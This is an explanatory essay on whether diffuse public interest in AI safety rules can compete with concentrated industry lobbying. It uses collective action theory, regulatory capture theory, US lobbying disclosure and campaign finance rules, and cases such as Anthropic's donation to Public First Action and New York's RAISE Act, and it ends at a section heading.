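# Can diffuse public interest in AI safety compete with concentrated industry lobbying?

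## What are the two sides in the contest over AI safety policy?

AI safety policy consists of laws and regulations meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. In the United States, most of it has only been proposed. Some states have passed laws that require AI companies to report to the authorities and penalize those that don't, but Congress had done little of substance by early 2026. The contest is over whether governments should adopt more such rules, how strict the rules should be, and whether a federal law should override state laws.

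The companies that build AI and their investors would bear most of the cost of safety rules. They have what political scientists call a concentrated interest, a stake held by a few people or firms, each with enough at risk to pay for influence. The public has a diffuse interest, a stake spread so thinly over so many people that each has little reason to act on it. If a rule makes a disastrous accident slightly less likely, several hundred million people are each slightly safer, but hardly any of them gains enough to justify spending an afternoon supporting it.

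A lower risk of AI accidents is also a public good in the economist's sense. Nobody can exclude anyone else from it, and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. For example, a rule that prevents an AI system from disabling a power grid protects everyone on the grid, including those who never wrote a letter or gave money to get the rule passed.

Some of the harms attributed to AI fall heavily on identifiable people: parents whose children came to harm after talking to chatbots, workers who lose their jobs, and residents who live next to a new data center. Opponents of regulation also say they speak for a diffuse interest, since the public would share in whatever medicines, services and growth a faster-moving industry produced. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, has said that state AI laws are "hurting innovation".

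### The actors

The best-known participants on the business side are the large technology firms (Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon), the specialist AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, the chipmaker Nvidia, and investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Trade associations, which companies fund to represent them jointly, do much of the lobbying. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study of federal lobbying records written for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main general business lobby, had more people lobbying on AI in 2025 than any single company. The records also include hospitals, retailers, film studios and weapons makers. Many of these use AI, and what they want from Congress may have little to do with safety.

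The organisations on the other side are more varied. AI safety nonprofits concentrate on severe risks, including human extinction. Consumer groups care more about fraud, privacy and harm to children, while civil rights groups care more about discrimination by automated systems and unions care more about jobs. They can all support the same bill without agreeing on what the problem is. Tanglis and O'Grady counted lobbying relationships, each consisting of one lobbyist working on AI for one client. These groups, together with universities and other non-corporate bodies, accounted for 18 percent of them.

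The contest is not simply industry against the public, and Anthropic is the clearest exception. It belongs to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that lobbied the White House in 2025 on behalf of companies that build and use data centers. It also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and defends state AI laws, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Public First Action may spend that money only on educating the public about AI policy. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by a nonprofit that wants tighter campaign finance law, counts Anthropic among the industry's big political donors, alongside OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. It seems fair to describe Anthropic both as a supporter of AI safeguards and as a big industry donor.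 We cannot tell from a firm's spending whether it wants safety rules because it believes in them, because they would burden its rivals more than itself, or both.

Leading the Future, the chief opponent of Public First Action, is also hard to classify. It is an election group whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, and it says it favours regulation through a single national framework. In New York it ended up supporting the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, but only after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties. It then spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version. Public First Action accepts that a comprehensive federal law could replace state law.

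Sorting the participants by position works better than sorting them by employer. The light-regulation side consists of the firms, investors and groups that oppose binding AI safety rules or want federal law to block state rules. The pro-safeguard side consists of the groups, donors and firms that want binding rules, whatever their motive. Leading the Future is on the light-regulation side by this test, though its leaders would object to the label. Anthropic is on the pro-safeguard side when it supports a safety bill, but it lobbies alongside the rest of the industry on data centers.

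### Channels of influence

Lobbying in the narrow sense means direct contact with officials, such as meeting with a senator's staff or emailing them a draft amendment. Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to call their representatives. Groups also pay for campaign advertising, and some advertise to change what voters think about an issue.

Companies also influence policy less visibly, through expert advice. Officials who must write rules for a technology they don't know well depend on experts, most of whom work for companies. Tanglis and O'Grady give an example from electricity policy. PJM Interconnection runs the wholesale power market across all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, and consults interested parties before it changes its rules. The consulting firm of Rich Glick, a former chairman of the federal commission that oversees PJM, represents the Data Center Coalition in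 those consultations, and that work does not show up in lobbying records.

Litigation can change policy when a legislature will not, as it has with the rules on political money. In June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, in a case brought by a Republican party committee, as Congressional Research Service's *Coordinated Party Expenditures* (2026) describes.

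### What lobbying reports contain

Most figures on AI lobbying come from the quarterly reports that lobbyists must file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The law's definitions determine what outsiders can learn from these reports, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) sets them out.

The law defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid to lobby, makes more than one contact with a covered official, and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, and political appointees in the agencies, but few career civil servants. A lobbying firm must register each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter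 on it.

The definition leaves gaps because one person has to meet every part of it to count as a lobbyist. The guidance describes a law firm with two lawyers working for the same client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and meets officials, while the other spends 25 percent on it but meets no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register, however much the client pays.

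Each quarterly report lists the client, the lobbyists, the general issue area, the specific issues (with any bill numbers), and the chambers of Congress and agencies that the lobbyists contacted. It also includes one good-faith estimate, either a lobbying firm's income from the client or the total lobbying expenses of an organisation with in-house lobbyists. Filers report amounts below $5,000 as "less than $5,000" and round larger amounts to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000.

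Several consequences follow for anyone who wants to measure AI lobbying:

- The sum covers everything the client lobbied on. If Microsoft's lobbyists discussed taxes, defence contracts and AI in the same quarter, the report does not divide the total among them.
- An organisation's total already includes what it paid to outside lobbying firms, and the part of its trade association dues that goes to lobbying. Adding up all the reports would count the same dollars twice.
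- Organisations may choose between definitions. Under the disclosure law's own definition, state lobbying and grassroots lobbying do not count. Many companies, trade associations and charities may use tax-law definitions instead, which include both, and they may not subtract them afterwards. Two organisations that did the same things could report different totals.

Filers do not have to state a position, so a company trying to defeat a safety bill and a nonprofit trying to pass it can file identical descriptions of the issue. Readers have to learn from other sources which side each was on.

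Federal lobbying reports also leave out most advertising. In another of the guidance's examples, a company hires one firm to help draw up a lobbying plan and a second to place advertisements asking citizens to contact their representatives. The company counts the cost of producing the plan but not the advertising fees. If an organisation uses the standard definition, its federal reports also leave out its state lobbying, though states have their own disclosure rules. These omissions matter a good deal for AI, where much of the activity has been in state capitals and in advertising.

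Researchers usually find AI lobbying by searching the issue descriptions for terms such as "artificial intelligence". Tanglis and O'Grady, who used this method, warn that it undercounts, because a client that wrote "energy infrastructure" may have been lobbying about data centers. It can also overstate the effort, because a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year counts the same as one who worked only on AI.

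The reports that lobbyists file seem reasonably accurate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits a sample for Congress every year, and its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that lobbyists could document the income or expenses on 94 percent of reports. However, about 22 percent of reports may have failed to properly disclose a lobbyist's former government post. The audit's larger limitation is that the law does not require GAO to look for organisations that should have registered but never did.

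### Super PACs and nonprofits

Separate rules govern campaign money. In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a federal candidate no more than $3,500 per election. A super PAC, a committee that spends money on elections but gives none to candidates, can accept contributions of any size. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) traces these committees to two 2010 court rulings. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend their own funds on advertisements for or against candidates. In *SpeechNow*, an appeals court held that the government could not cap contributions to groups that only do this kind of independent spending.

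Super PACs may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions. They may not take money from foreign nationals or federal contractors, according to *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* by the Federal Election Commission, which enforces the campaign finance laws. The ban on contractors is limited because it applies to the company and not to the people who became rich from it. Although Palantir, a software company with large federal contracts, cannot give to a super PAC, its co-founder Joe Lonsdale can, and he has donated to Leading the Future.

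A super PAC can raise unlimited money, but it must not coordinate its spending with candidates or parties. The June 2026 ruling freed only the parties' own spending, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that outside groups are still barred from coordinating. A super PAC must also report its donors and spending to the FEC, but if a listed donor is another organisation, the original source of the money can stay hidden.

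That other organisation is often a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which covers "social welfare" groups. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, explains that these groups may lobby without limit and also campaign, so long as campaigning is not their primary activity. They must report large gifts to the tax authorities, but the donors' names are generally not made public. Critics call this "dark money", and both sides of the AI contest use it. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, and the public knows about the $20 million from Anthropic because Anthropic announced it.

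Unions and trade associations have similar freedom to lobby and campaign, but charities, which fall under section 501(c)(3), are more restricted. They may not take part in election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of what they do. A charity can choose a numerical limit in place of that vague standard. It may then spend up to 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying and a smaller share of the rest, falling in steps to 5 percent, but never more than $1 million a year without paying a tax. A charity reaches that ceiling with a budget of $17 million, and one with a budget of $100 million has the same limit. Donors can deduct gifts to charities, but an advocacy group that wants to match a trade association's lobbying has to raise at least some of its money without offering that deduction.

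### Three stages of success

Influence is difficult to observe directly, so it helps to define winning in advance. A cause can succeed at three stages: getting on the agenda, passing a law, and keeping that law effective. A cause is on the agenda when officials treat the problem as one they have to decide about, with hearings, bills and votes. A law stays effective if it survives repeal attempts, court challenges, thin budgets and preemption (when a higher government's law cancels or blocks a lower one's), and if the regulator does not come to serve the companies it regulates.

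The RAISE Act shows why winning at one stage is not enough. Its supporters got a law, but it was weaker than they wanted, and Republicans in Congress have since tried to override state AI laws.

A law can also remain in force while its enforcement lapses, and campaign finance is again an example. The FEC needs a quorum of four of its six members to vote to act on violations. CBS News reported in 2026 that only two members were left and that the commission had lacked a quorum since May 2025. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee did not send two nominees to the full Senate until December 1, 2026, after the midterm elections.

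Blocking a bill counts as a win for the side that opposed it. The light-regulation side wins when a safety bill dies in committee, even if the press doesn't report it. The pro-safeguard side also wins whenever a preemption bill fails in Congress, although that makes no one safer than before.

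## Why do small groups with large stakes usually out-organise the public?

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, even if they are rational and agree completely about what they want and how to get it. Social scientists had long assumed that they would.

When steelmakers win a tariff, every steelmaker can charge more, including those that did nothing to win it. Olson called this kind of benefit a collective good, meaning a public good for the members of a particular group. Each member does best if the others pay for the lobbying, and one that takes the benefit without contributing is a free rider. A group has a collective action problem when all its members would gain from a joint effort but each gains more by leaving it to the rest.

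Olson argued that members of a large group have little incentive to contribute, even if they understand that nobody gets anything when nobody contributes. He compared them to farmers in a competitive market. Wheat farmers would all earn more if they all grew less, because the price would rise. But one farm's harvest has no noticeable effect on the price, so no farmer leaves a field empty to raise it. A farmer who did would simply have less wheat to sell. Similarly, one member's dues make no noticeable difference to a large lobbying organisation, and nobody else resigns because one person did. Olson also pointed out that no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions instead of taxes, even though governments can draw on patriotism and provide services that everybody needs.

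### When one member will pay alone

Small groups can escape the problem, and Olson worked out when. Call the cost of getting the good C and its total value to the group V. If a member receives a share F of that value, the good is worth F × V to that member. Paying the whole bill alone makes sense if F × V is greater than C, or, dividing both sides by V, if

F > C / V.

Suppose a tax change would save an industry $100 million and a campaign to get it would cost $10 million. The ratio of cost to value, C / V, is then one tenth, so any firm that would receive more than a tenth of the savings would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. In an industry of 1,000 equal firms, each would save only $100,000, so none would pay for a $10 million campaign.

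Even when someone pays, the group tends to get less of the shared benefit than would be best for it. The paying member stops when its own share of any extra benefit no longer covers the extra cost, ignoring what the others would gain. Smaller members already enjoy whatever the largest one has bought, so they often contribute nothing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

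Olson sorted groups by their members' incentives to contribute. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the group's goal to pay for it alone, so the group will probably get what it wants. In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough that members notice when one stops paying, and they may or may not reach a deal. A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Olson argued that such a group will not act without a selective incentive, which is a benefit only for those who contribute or a penalty only for those who don't. Large groups are also expensive to organise, because somebody has to find the members, get them to agree and pay a staff before the group achieves anything.

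The American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby, shows how a selective incentive works. In its early years, farmers who joined their local bureau were the first to get help from the county agent, a government-paid adviser on farming methods. Farmers who stayed out were helped last or not at all. This help alone made the dues worth paying, and Olson thought that the lobbying power of large organisations was usually a by-product of services like this. Unions relied on compulsory membership. Social pressure can also get people to contribute where members know one another, as in small groups and large organisations made up of many small ones.

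### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Congress is considering an AI safety law that would be worth $50 to each of 250 million adults, or $12.5 billion in all, and would cost five AI firms $1 billion each. A $50 million campaign is enough to decide the outcome, and each dollar spent shifts the odds by one fifty-millionth.

| | One adult | One firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the law | $50 | $1 billion |
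| Contribution | $25 | $10 million |
| Change in the odds | 0.00005 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Expected return | $0.000025 | $200 million |
| Share of own side's total stake (F) | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 5 |
| Share needed to pay alone (C / V) | 1 in 250 | 1 in 100 |

The adult gets back almost none of the $25, while the firm gets back $20 for every dollar it spends. Any one of the five firms would gain even if it paid for the entire campaign. The public loses, although its total stake is 2.5 times as large as the firms'. If every adult had given 20 cents, the public could have paid for a $50 million campaign of its own, but finding each adult and persuading them to give would cost far more than 20 cents.

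The result depends on a few assumptions, most importantly that five firms share the industry's loss. If 500 firms stood to lose $10 million each, the industry's stake would still be $5 billion, but a dollar from any one firm would return only 20 cents to it, so none would have a selfish reason to give. In this example, a firm gains from giving only if fewer than 100 equal firms share the loss. The industry's advantage therefore comes from the concentration of its stake, not merely from being made up of businesses.

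The example also assumes that people care only about their own $50. Someone who cared equally about everyone else's $50 would count the whole $12.5 billion, and a $25 gift would then be worth $6,250 in expectation, or $3,750 after subtracting the firms' losses. The example treats each dollar as counting equally, but real campaigns may achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. Finally, it assumes that only money decides the outcome, when legislators also want votes and the public has nearly all of them.

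### Regulation as something industries buy

Olson mainly explained who organises, while the Chicago economist George Stigler asked what organised groups get from the state. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will solve its collective action problem better than its customers will. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) then treated regulation as something industries buy. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can offer both in return for a subsidy, a barrier to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products or help in fixing prices.

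Voters rarely stop such a deal, because it costs each of them too little to be worth the effort of learning about it. Stigler compared politics to a filter that lets strong preferences through and removes weak ones, even those of a majority. His main example was the quota on imported oil, which he reckoned cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. He was confident that voters would have rejected it in a direct and informed vote. He argued that the refiners preferred the quota to a cash subsidy because they would have had to share the cash with every new refiner.

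Stigler's statistical evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which were starting to take freight from the railroads. He found that limits were looser where more farmers had trucks, where the state had better roads, and where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances, for which trucks hardly competed. For four-wheel trucks, these differences accounted for about half of the variation in limits among the 48 states. He also tried to predict when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, with much weaker results. More than half of those estimates were statistically insignificant.

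Stigler's best-known line is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now associate his article with regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses that phrase. An essay in ProMarket calls the line overstated, which seems right. Stigler admitted that some rules plainly hurt the industries they cover, but he treated them as exceptions. A safety law that AI firms oppose would be one. His theory is a reason to expect few such laws, and to check whom they favour when they pass.

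Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explained why industries seldom get everything they want. In his model, an official who raises an industry's profits gains support from producers and loses some from consumers, who pay higher prices. The official stops once the next increase would lose more support than it gained, so the industry ends up with less than a monopolist's profit. Even poorly organised consumers get some protection, as long as some of them notice the higher prices and vote accordingly.

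*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) identifies waste as another limit. When a policy takes more from the losers than it gives the winners, economists call the difference a deadweight cost. As that cost rises, the winners have less to fight for and the losers have more reason to resist. Becker concluded that the same competition among groups can lead governments both to correct market failures and to favour the powerful. In the invented example, defeating the law saves the firms $5 billion and costs the public $12.5 billion, so the deadweight cost works in the public's favour. But the outcome in Becker's model also depends on how efficiently each group turns effort into pressure, and the public in the example produces none.

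Peltzman later argued that even regulation with real benefits can protect large firms from competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far better than small ones can. The banking rules that Congress passed in 2010 made compliance expensive, and many smaller banks left the business. Requiring costly outside audits of AI models could likewise make the public safer while helping the biggest developers. But regulation does not always favour large firms. Stigler had found that oil regulators granted the smallest refiners an import quota of 11.4 percent of the oil they processed and the largest 3.8 percent. Legislators can also exempt small developers from a rule.

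### Where AI safety rules fit

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their benefits are concentrated or diffuse and whether their costs are, which gives four kinds of politics. The AI examples below are additions to his scheme.

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | Older example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Pollution limits on factories | Safety testing and incident reporting by leading developers |
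| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | Licences that keep out new barbers | A licence that only the largest AI developers can afford |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Railroads against truckers | Payments from AI firms to publishers for training data |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Social Security | A tax-funded government laboratory that tests AI models |

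Most proposed AI safety rules belong in the first row. Wilson named that kind of politics after the policy entrepreneur, someone who puts time and reputation into organising a cause when the people it would benefit have not. A federal law that only cancelled state safety rules would look more like client politics, because a few companies would save money and everyone else would lose a little protection.

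Supporters and opponents of a rule argue partly about whether its costs and benefits are diffuse or concentrated. Opponents who warn of slower growth are describing the costs as diffuse, while supporters who bring bereaved parents to a hearing are showing that some of the benefits are concentrated. It may therefore be easier to organise support for rules on chatbots and children than for rules on catastrophic accidents, even if the accidents would do more harm in total.

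Under Wilson's scheme, the public can still win when a policy's benefits are spread widely and its costs fall on a small group. Governments had already passed many environmental and consumer laws of this kind by the time he wrote, and they are hard to explain with Olson's theory alone.

### When larger groups do better

One problem with Olson's account is that a group's size doesn't always make it less likely to act. Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that the effect of size depends on cost. If a good costs more when more people share it, as a cash payment to every farmer does, larger groups will act less often. If the cost hardly changes, larger groups should act more often, because they have more resources and are more likely to include a critical mass of people with both a strong interest and the means to act on it.

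A safety law is a good of this less expensive kind because it costs about as much to pass whether it protects one million people or 250 million. In Olson's terms, adding people lowers each person's share, F, but raises the total value, V, so each person's stake, the product of the two, stays at $50. Nobody's reason to contribute gets weaker as the group grows. The public in the example doesn't organise because each stake is small. If one of the 250 million adults valued the law at more than $50 million, out of conviction or for any other reason, that person would be willing to pay for the whole campaign. Stakes in real groups are uneven in this way, and a cause with a wealthy patron doesn't need everyone to contribute.

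The outcome also depends on whether early or later contributions achieve more. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira's *A Theory of the Critical Mass* compares two patterns. Where the first contributions achieve the most, a few committed people tend to provide some of the good while everyone else contributes nothing. Where contributions achieve little until many have accumulated, the main obstacle is getting started, but a critical mass that makes the early contributions can draw in many others. Passing a law seems closer to the second pattern, because the benefits of a campaign don't rise steadily with each contribution.

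Time and effort differ from money because each extra hour is harder to spare, so people with small stakes can each do a little with almost no burden. Suppose the burden on each member grows with the square of their effort, and each unit of effort moves the odds equally. Each member then works in proportion to their stake, so a group's total effort depends only on its total stake, however many people share it. In the example, the public would put in 2.5 times as much effort as the firms. This result is fragile because firms can hire a second lobbyist for about the price of the first, and each adult's contribution would be so tiny that the effort of looking up a representative's phone number would outweigh it. The result is more plausible for acts that people hardly notice as a burden. Olson allowed for these, observing that many people who would never give a party money or time will vote for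 it, at least in good weather.

Experiments also give some reason to doubt Olson. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory games with groups of up to 100 people. Large groups provided a public good as well as small ones did, even when one person's contribution made almost no difference. This is evidence against the idea that people stop contributing as soon as their own effect becomes negligible. It is weaker evidence about national politics, because the experimenters had brought the players together and explained the choice to them, while most citizens will never hear of a particular AI bill.

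People who give for moral reasons pose a more basic problem. Olson accepted that guilt can be a selective incentive, because only those who fail to contribute feel it. He declined to explain any real lobby this way, partly because nobody can verify another person's motives. He also argued that rational people would not give to a large group even if they cared only about others, because the gift would not noticeably help anyone. He compared such a donor to a man fighting a flood with a pail. This last argument is unconvincing, because the $25 gift in the worked example has an expected value of $6,250 across the whole public, even though it does nothing noticeable for any one person.

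People who care only about themselves still face the free-rider problem even if they believe AI might cause human extinction. Olson noted in passing that if a movement promised a practically infinite benefit, a tiny increase in the odds of getting it could be worth a member's contribution. But most people put a finite value on their own survival. Take an adult who values theirs at $10 million and thinks the invented law would lower their risk of dying by one percentage point. Their stake in the law is $100,000 instead of $50, but their $25 gift still returns only 5 cents. The gift would be worthwhile only if they also cared about other people's survival.

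Olson conceded that his theory was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, which work for people other than their own supporters. Many AI safety nonprofits look more like these than like consumer associations protecting their members' money. His theory explains why the general public doesn't join them in large numbers, but it does little to predict how much their committed donors will give.

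### Free riding among rival firms

Firms also have a collective action problem. Each AI developer would like the others to pay for defeating a costly rule, since it would benefit just as much. In the worked example this affects only who pays, because every firm would fund the campaign alone if it had to. In a less concentrated industry, or where a rule costs each firm less, the campaign might not happen. *When Olson Meets Dahl* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2019) shows that free riding also weakens a lobby when each member's preferences are known only to that member. A firm can then understate how much it cares and leave the others to pay more.

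Trade associations address this problem partly by being small. Olson cited a mid-century count of 421 associations in the American metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. He also cited a study that found that in almost half of trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly 50 percent of the cost. Besides lobbying, many associations sold services that only members could get, such as trade statistics, credit references on customers or help collecting debts.

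Rivalry between firms hinders lobbying less than it hinders price-fixing. Firms that want to hold up prices need nearly every competitor to cooperate, since a single holdout can undercut the rest and take their sales. A lobbying campaign can succeed with half the industry, and a holdout who enjoys lower taxes or looser rules takes nothing away from the firms that paid, so competitors who could never agree on prices can still fund a lobbyist together. A rule that would hurt some firms and help others is a more serious obstacle. An AI trade association that included both Anthropic and the opponents of a safety bill might struggle to take any position on it.

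Olson thought that particular industries had disproportionate influence over matters that concerned mainly them, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, but that business as a whole was a latent group like any other. In one general business organisation, the National Association of Manufacturers, about 5 percent of the members supplied half of the money. Such organisations had failed to stop the growth of social-welfare laws and progressive taxes, where they met organised opponents. If he was right, AI developers should be most effective on technical provisions that few outsiders follow, such as the definition of a reportable incident, and less effective once a dispute draws in unions, churches and parents' groups.

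## How can a diffuse interest gain power without every member contributing?

Groups working for broad causes multiplied in the United States around the time Olson argued that they should be rare. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, Walker (1983) surveyed 564 national membership groups, including 117 "citizen groups" that anyone could join regardless of occupation. Half of the citizen groups had started since 1960, and over those 20 years they multiplied twice as fast as groups built around an occupation. Walker acknowledged that part of this growth may be an illusion, because his survey could not include groups that had already disbanded.

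Olson would say these groups lasted because they sold something only members could get. The American Association of Retired Persons and its sister group for retired teachers grew this way, from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, by offering insurance, travel and discounts. But only about 15 percent of the citizen groups offered insurance, and on average the citizen groups earned about 1 percent of their revenue from insurance commissions and direct services to individuals, so something else kept them going. Researchers have described at least seven ways around the collective action problem, and in most of them a few people do the work that everyone else leaves undone.

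### Entrepreneurs

Robert Salisbury's exchange theory (1969) treats the founder of a group like the founder of a business. The founder puts up the starting capital, offers members benefits in return for dues, and continues as long as the group yields a surplus, such as a salary for the founder. The political scientist Paul Sabatier notes that Salisbury gave the founder a critical role but agreed with Olson that the main motive was material self-interest. On this account, a group fails when its members no longer think the benefits are worth the dues.

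In Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation*, a policy entrepreneur can advance a diffuse interest without the public having to join anything. The entrepreneur exposes a scandal or seizes on a crisis, puts a bill's opponents on the defensive, and ties the bill to something nearly everyone values, such as health or clean air.

In the interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026), Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, the political scientists who wrote *Billionaire Backlash*, discuss several policy entrepreneurs. Margrethe Vestager pushed through two major laws on digital platforms as the European Union's competition commissioner. Max Schrems, working outside government, spent years fighting Facebook and other companies in court over privacy. Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer, collected signatures for a state privacy law, pressed legislators to pass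 it, and then fought the interest groups that tried to change it.

Culpepper thinks such people have tenacity in common. That seems right but is hard to use for prediction, because equally stubborn campaigners who lost are less likely to become known. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* (1996) argues that researchers had long concentrated on why people join groups and knew little about what the leaders do. A cause that depends on one person can also stall when that person loses office or moves on.

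### Patrons

Most citizen groups need outside money to get started. In Walker's survey, 89 percent had received it, compared with 34 percent of profit-sector groups, which are mostly trade associations. Firms in one industry often know each other already and can start a group on a tiny budget, while a citizen group has to pay staff to find its supporters.

Citizen groups also went on depending on patrons after they were established, as their average budgets for 1980 show.

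| Share of revenue | Citizen groups | Profit-sector groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | 36% | 77% |
| Publications and conferences | 11% | 12% |
| Outside gifts and grants | 43% | 3% |
| Other | 10% | 8% |

The table understates how much business groups rely on patrons, because large firms often give their support as dues. The US Chamber of Commerce had 215,000 members in 1981, who paid $265 on average, but a handful of major corporations paid more than $75,000 each.

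Wealthy individuals took the biggest risks. Of the groups they supported, 42 percent had started with individuals as their only kind of patron. The equivalent figures were 16 percent for foundations and 13 percent for government agencies, which usually waited until a group had a track record.

A patron can withdraw its money, however. Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student group, had more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but its main income was grants from the United Auto Workers. When the group became too extreme for the union, the grants stopped and the group's staff operation collapsed almost at once. A patron can also embarrass a group. The National Student Association nearly folded in 1967 after the press revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had funded it for years. Public First Action runs both risks with Anthropic's $20 million, since Anthropic could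 stop giving and critics can point to Anthropic's commercial interests.

### Politicians who fear a rival

More than half of the 46 groups for the elderly in Walker's sample formed after Congress created Medicare in 1965. This raises the question of why politicians would help people who have not organised.

*Legislators and Interest Groups* (Denzau and Munger, 1986) presents a model in which voters who care about an issue get some representation without organising, because legislators want votes as well as campaign money from interest groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company wants an exemption from liability and that every $50 of campaign money wins a legislator one vote. In a district where nobody cares about the exemption, the legislator loses no votes by helping the company. In a district where helping would lose 2,000 votes, the company would have to give $100,000 just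 to offset the loss. Companies therefore look for legislators whose voters are indifferent.

The protection is weaker than it sounds. The company may need only one legislator with indifferent voters, if that legislator chairs the relevant committee, and most voters have no opinion on AI liability.

R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) extends the idea to voters who are not yet paying attention. Before voting, a cautious legislator considers how they would react if a challenger publicized the vote in the next campaign. Arnold argued that this threat works only if voters can trace a harm back to the legislator, which requires them to notice it, connect it to a government action, and see that their own representative contributed. Voters can easily blame a member of Congress who votes to preempt state AI laws in a separate, recorded vote, but not one who votes for a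 thousand-page spending bill containing the same clause.

Political parties may court diffuse groups mainly to keep them from joining the other side. *Strength in Numbers* (Ferrant, 2021) cites examples from research on American trade policy and Latin American public services.

### Salience and focusing events

How much politicians have to fear depends on an issue's salience, which is how much attention voters and the press give it, whatever their opinions on it. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2010), a book on the rules for corporate takeovers, concludes that business loses influence over an issue as the public comes to care about it more.

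Culpepper calls policymaking that gets little public attention "quiet politics". Managers do well in it partly because they know much more about the subject than policymakers do (Understanding Society, *Quiet politics*, 2011), and partly because they or their appointees often sit on the expert committees that settle technical questions. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) adds that public attention is limited, so voters can discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs stricter rules may still vote based on housing costs.

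Public attention helps diffuse interests, but business can still win on widely publicized issues. Swiss voters backed a popular initiative on executive pay that business had opposed, but they rejected an inheritance tax after business associations persuaded much of the press that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms. Attention may also fade before officials settle the technical details.

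Sometimes an accident or scandal suddenly draws public attention to an issue that had received little. Thomas Birkland, who did much of the early research on these focusing events, defined them narrowly in 1998. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must do harm or point to greater harm to come. The harm must fall on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at the same time. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) drops the last two conditions, noting that the 2008 financial crisis hurt people everywhere and that Goldman Sachs knew the market was falling before the public did. The looser definition suits AI better, since a developer may well know about a dangerous failure of its own system long before anyone else.

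Culpepper and colleagues also tested whether scandals change public opinion. They surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and later had some of them read news coverage of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data. In all four countries, the readers' support for regulating technology companies grew, and they thought the issue more important. Anger explained part of the change. People who came to see the issue as more important were also more willing to take political action, though this was only a correlation.

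This experiment is good evidence that coverage of a scandal can change opinion, but much weaker evidence that scandals produce laws. It measured what people said after reading an article, and no legislators took part.

In Lee and Culpepper's experiments, stories about victims mostly didn't move opinion more than a plain account of what a company had done, though Lee had strongly suspected they would. This gives reason to doubt that the public responds more to bereaved parents than to the misconduct itself, although a senator who hears the parents testify might.

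Even after an event that angers the public, someone has to push for new rules. The 2008 crash was not enough by itself to produce strong financial rules, according to a review of *Billionaire Backlash* in Prospect. In the interview with Grossmann, Culpepper says that public anger creates an opportunity, but a policy entrepreneur has to use it to get a proposal passed. He also expects organised companies to weaken the resulting law over the following years.

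### Moving the fight elsewhere

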